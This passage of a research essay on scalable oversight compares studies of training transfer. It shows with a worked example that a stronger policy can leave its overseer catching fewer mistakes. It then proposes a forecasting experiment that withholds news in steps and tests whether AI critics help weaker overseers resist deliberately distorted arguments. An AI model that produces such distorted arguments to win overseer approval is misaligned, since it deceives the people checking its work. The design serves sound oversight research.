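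Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did not bring a comparable improvement in conversation. The conversation score is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older version of GPT-4. Training with an answer key raised this score to about 65%, and a model that other researchers had trained with an answer key on 46 times as many prompts scored no higher. The same asymmetry appeared with an 8-billion-parameter model.

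An earlier study, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found much less transfer. It started with a Llama model already trained to follow instructions. Training this model only on conversation lowered its mathematics score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training it only on mathematics raised its conversation score from 27.8 to 34.9, compared with 50.4 for training only on conversation. Training it on both at once raised its mathematics score to 57.3% and its conversation score to 57.1. The studies used different models, rewards and training methods, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Yin and colleagues worked mainly with models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and almost any training may bring out abilities that such models already have.

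Even the more favourable study provides little evidence about tasks that can only be judged. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can judge ordinary writing fairly reliably, although its quality is hard to define. The same is probably true of most conversation. The conversation gain also depends on the judge. Conversation training beat mathematics training by 15.2 points according to the main AI judge but by only 7.7 according to a second one, and nobody has correct answers that would show which judge is closer.

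### Why a better policy does not mean a better overseer

These studies measure the policy's skill, but the bridging argument is about the overseer's ability to tell good work from bad. Either can improve while the other gets worse.

Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right. The overseer accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 27% of the accepted answers are wrong. After training, the policy gets 80 right, and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The overseer accepts 72 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Only 18% of the accepted answers are now wrong, and the overseer's overall accuracy has risen from 74% to 76%. But the overseer now catches only a fifth of the policy's mistakes, down from half.

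Anyone using the accepted answers would be better off, at least while the policy's mistakes were harmless. But the overseer would protect them far less if the policy began to make serious mistakes or to deceive. To measure whether the overseer's reliability transfers, researchers would have to keep the policy's answers fixed and change only the resources available to the overseer.

### A design that removes the truth in steps

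Researchers could keep the same questions throughout and reduce the overseer's access to the truth one step at a time. Before scoring each step, they would predict its result from the results of earlier steps.

Suppose researchers collect 1,500 yes-or-no forecasting questions. For each one, a strong model writes a forecast and an argument, using only news available 16 days before the outcome. The forecasts and arguments then stay fixed while separate groups of overseers read the arguments and give their own probabilities. Depending on their group, overseers can read news up to four, eight, 12 or 16 days before the outcome. The 16-day group has no later news to check the forecast against, so it has to judge the argument on its merits. Half of each group also gets help from an AI critic, which can read only the same news as the overseer.

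The results might look like this, with lower Brier scores being better:

| Latest news available | Score without critic | Score with critic | Benefit of critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days before outcome | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 8 days before | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| 12 days before | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| 16 days before | Sealed | Sealed | Predicted: 0.015 |

The researchers score the first three groups and keep the 16-day judgements sealed. If they have decided in advance to fit a straight line, and the first three benefits are g₁, g₂ and g₃, then

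predicted benefit = (4g₃ + g₂ − 2g₁)/3

which is 0.015 here. They record this prediction, open the sealed judgements and score them against the outcomes. They could rehearse the procedure by predicting the 12-day result from the first two.

The prediction needs a margin of error. Suppose the critic's benefit has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and its values at any two steps have a correlation of 0.5. If the straight line is right, the 16-day benefit should then fall between about 0.005 and 0.025 in 95% of experiments with 1,500 independent questions. Using new questions at every step would require about twice as many per step for the same precision.

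If the benefit at 16 days were zero, or if a critic made overseers worse, that would be evidence against carrying the findings over to tasks that can only be judged. The trend would have failed even though the questions, arguments and type of assistance stayed the same, so there would be little reason to extend it to research agendas, where all three differ.

An average benefit can also obscure the most important failure, which is the critic not helping overseers resist distorted arguments. To test for this, the researchers could have the model argue for a deliberately distorted forecast on half the questions and calculate the benefit separately for those. If the overall prediction held but the critic no longer helped on those questions, that would also be evidence against the findings carrying over.

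A successful prediction would support only the assumption that benefits change in a regular way, and only for forecasts. The researchers could then repeat the experiment on biographies, withholding sources in steps instead of recent news. To test whether the trend holds on a different task, they could predict the critic's benefit on simulated vaccination questions, which would never resolve in the real world.

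Much of the equipment for testing this already exists. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can forecast the same event from several past dates. When 12 models could search the news, their average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better, was 0.670 for the earliest third of dates and 0.606 for the latest third. Without search, the score stayed flat across dates. Changing the date limit therefore changes how much the models can find out. Lee and colleagues also suggest varying how much information models receive about simulated worlds. But both projects test forecasters, and neither has a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's argument.

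Some events in *Forecast-Dojo* may be too short for this purpose, since the minimum is just over a week. Ye and colleagues also kept only events with enough news coverage to support a forecast, and the archive is unsuitable for people who remember the events. Human overseers could instead judge live questions, starting 16 days before the expected outcome, with a new group taking over every four days. Researchers would seal the first group's judgements until they had scored the later groups' judgements.

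Because the arguments never change, this design can't show whether models learn new ways to mislead as checks disappear. To find out, the researchers could train a separate copy of the model against the overseers at each step and measure how often its wrong forecasts win approval. If that rate rose gradually from four days to 12 and then jumped at 16, that would be evidence that something new happens when the overseer has nothing left to check.
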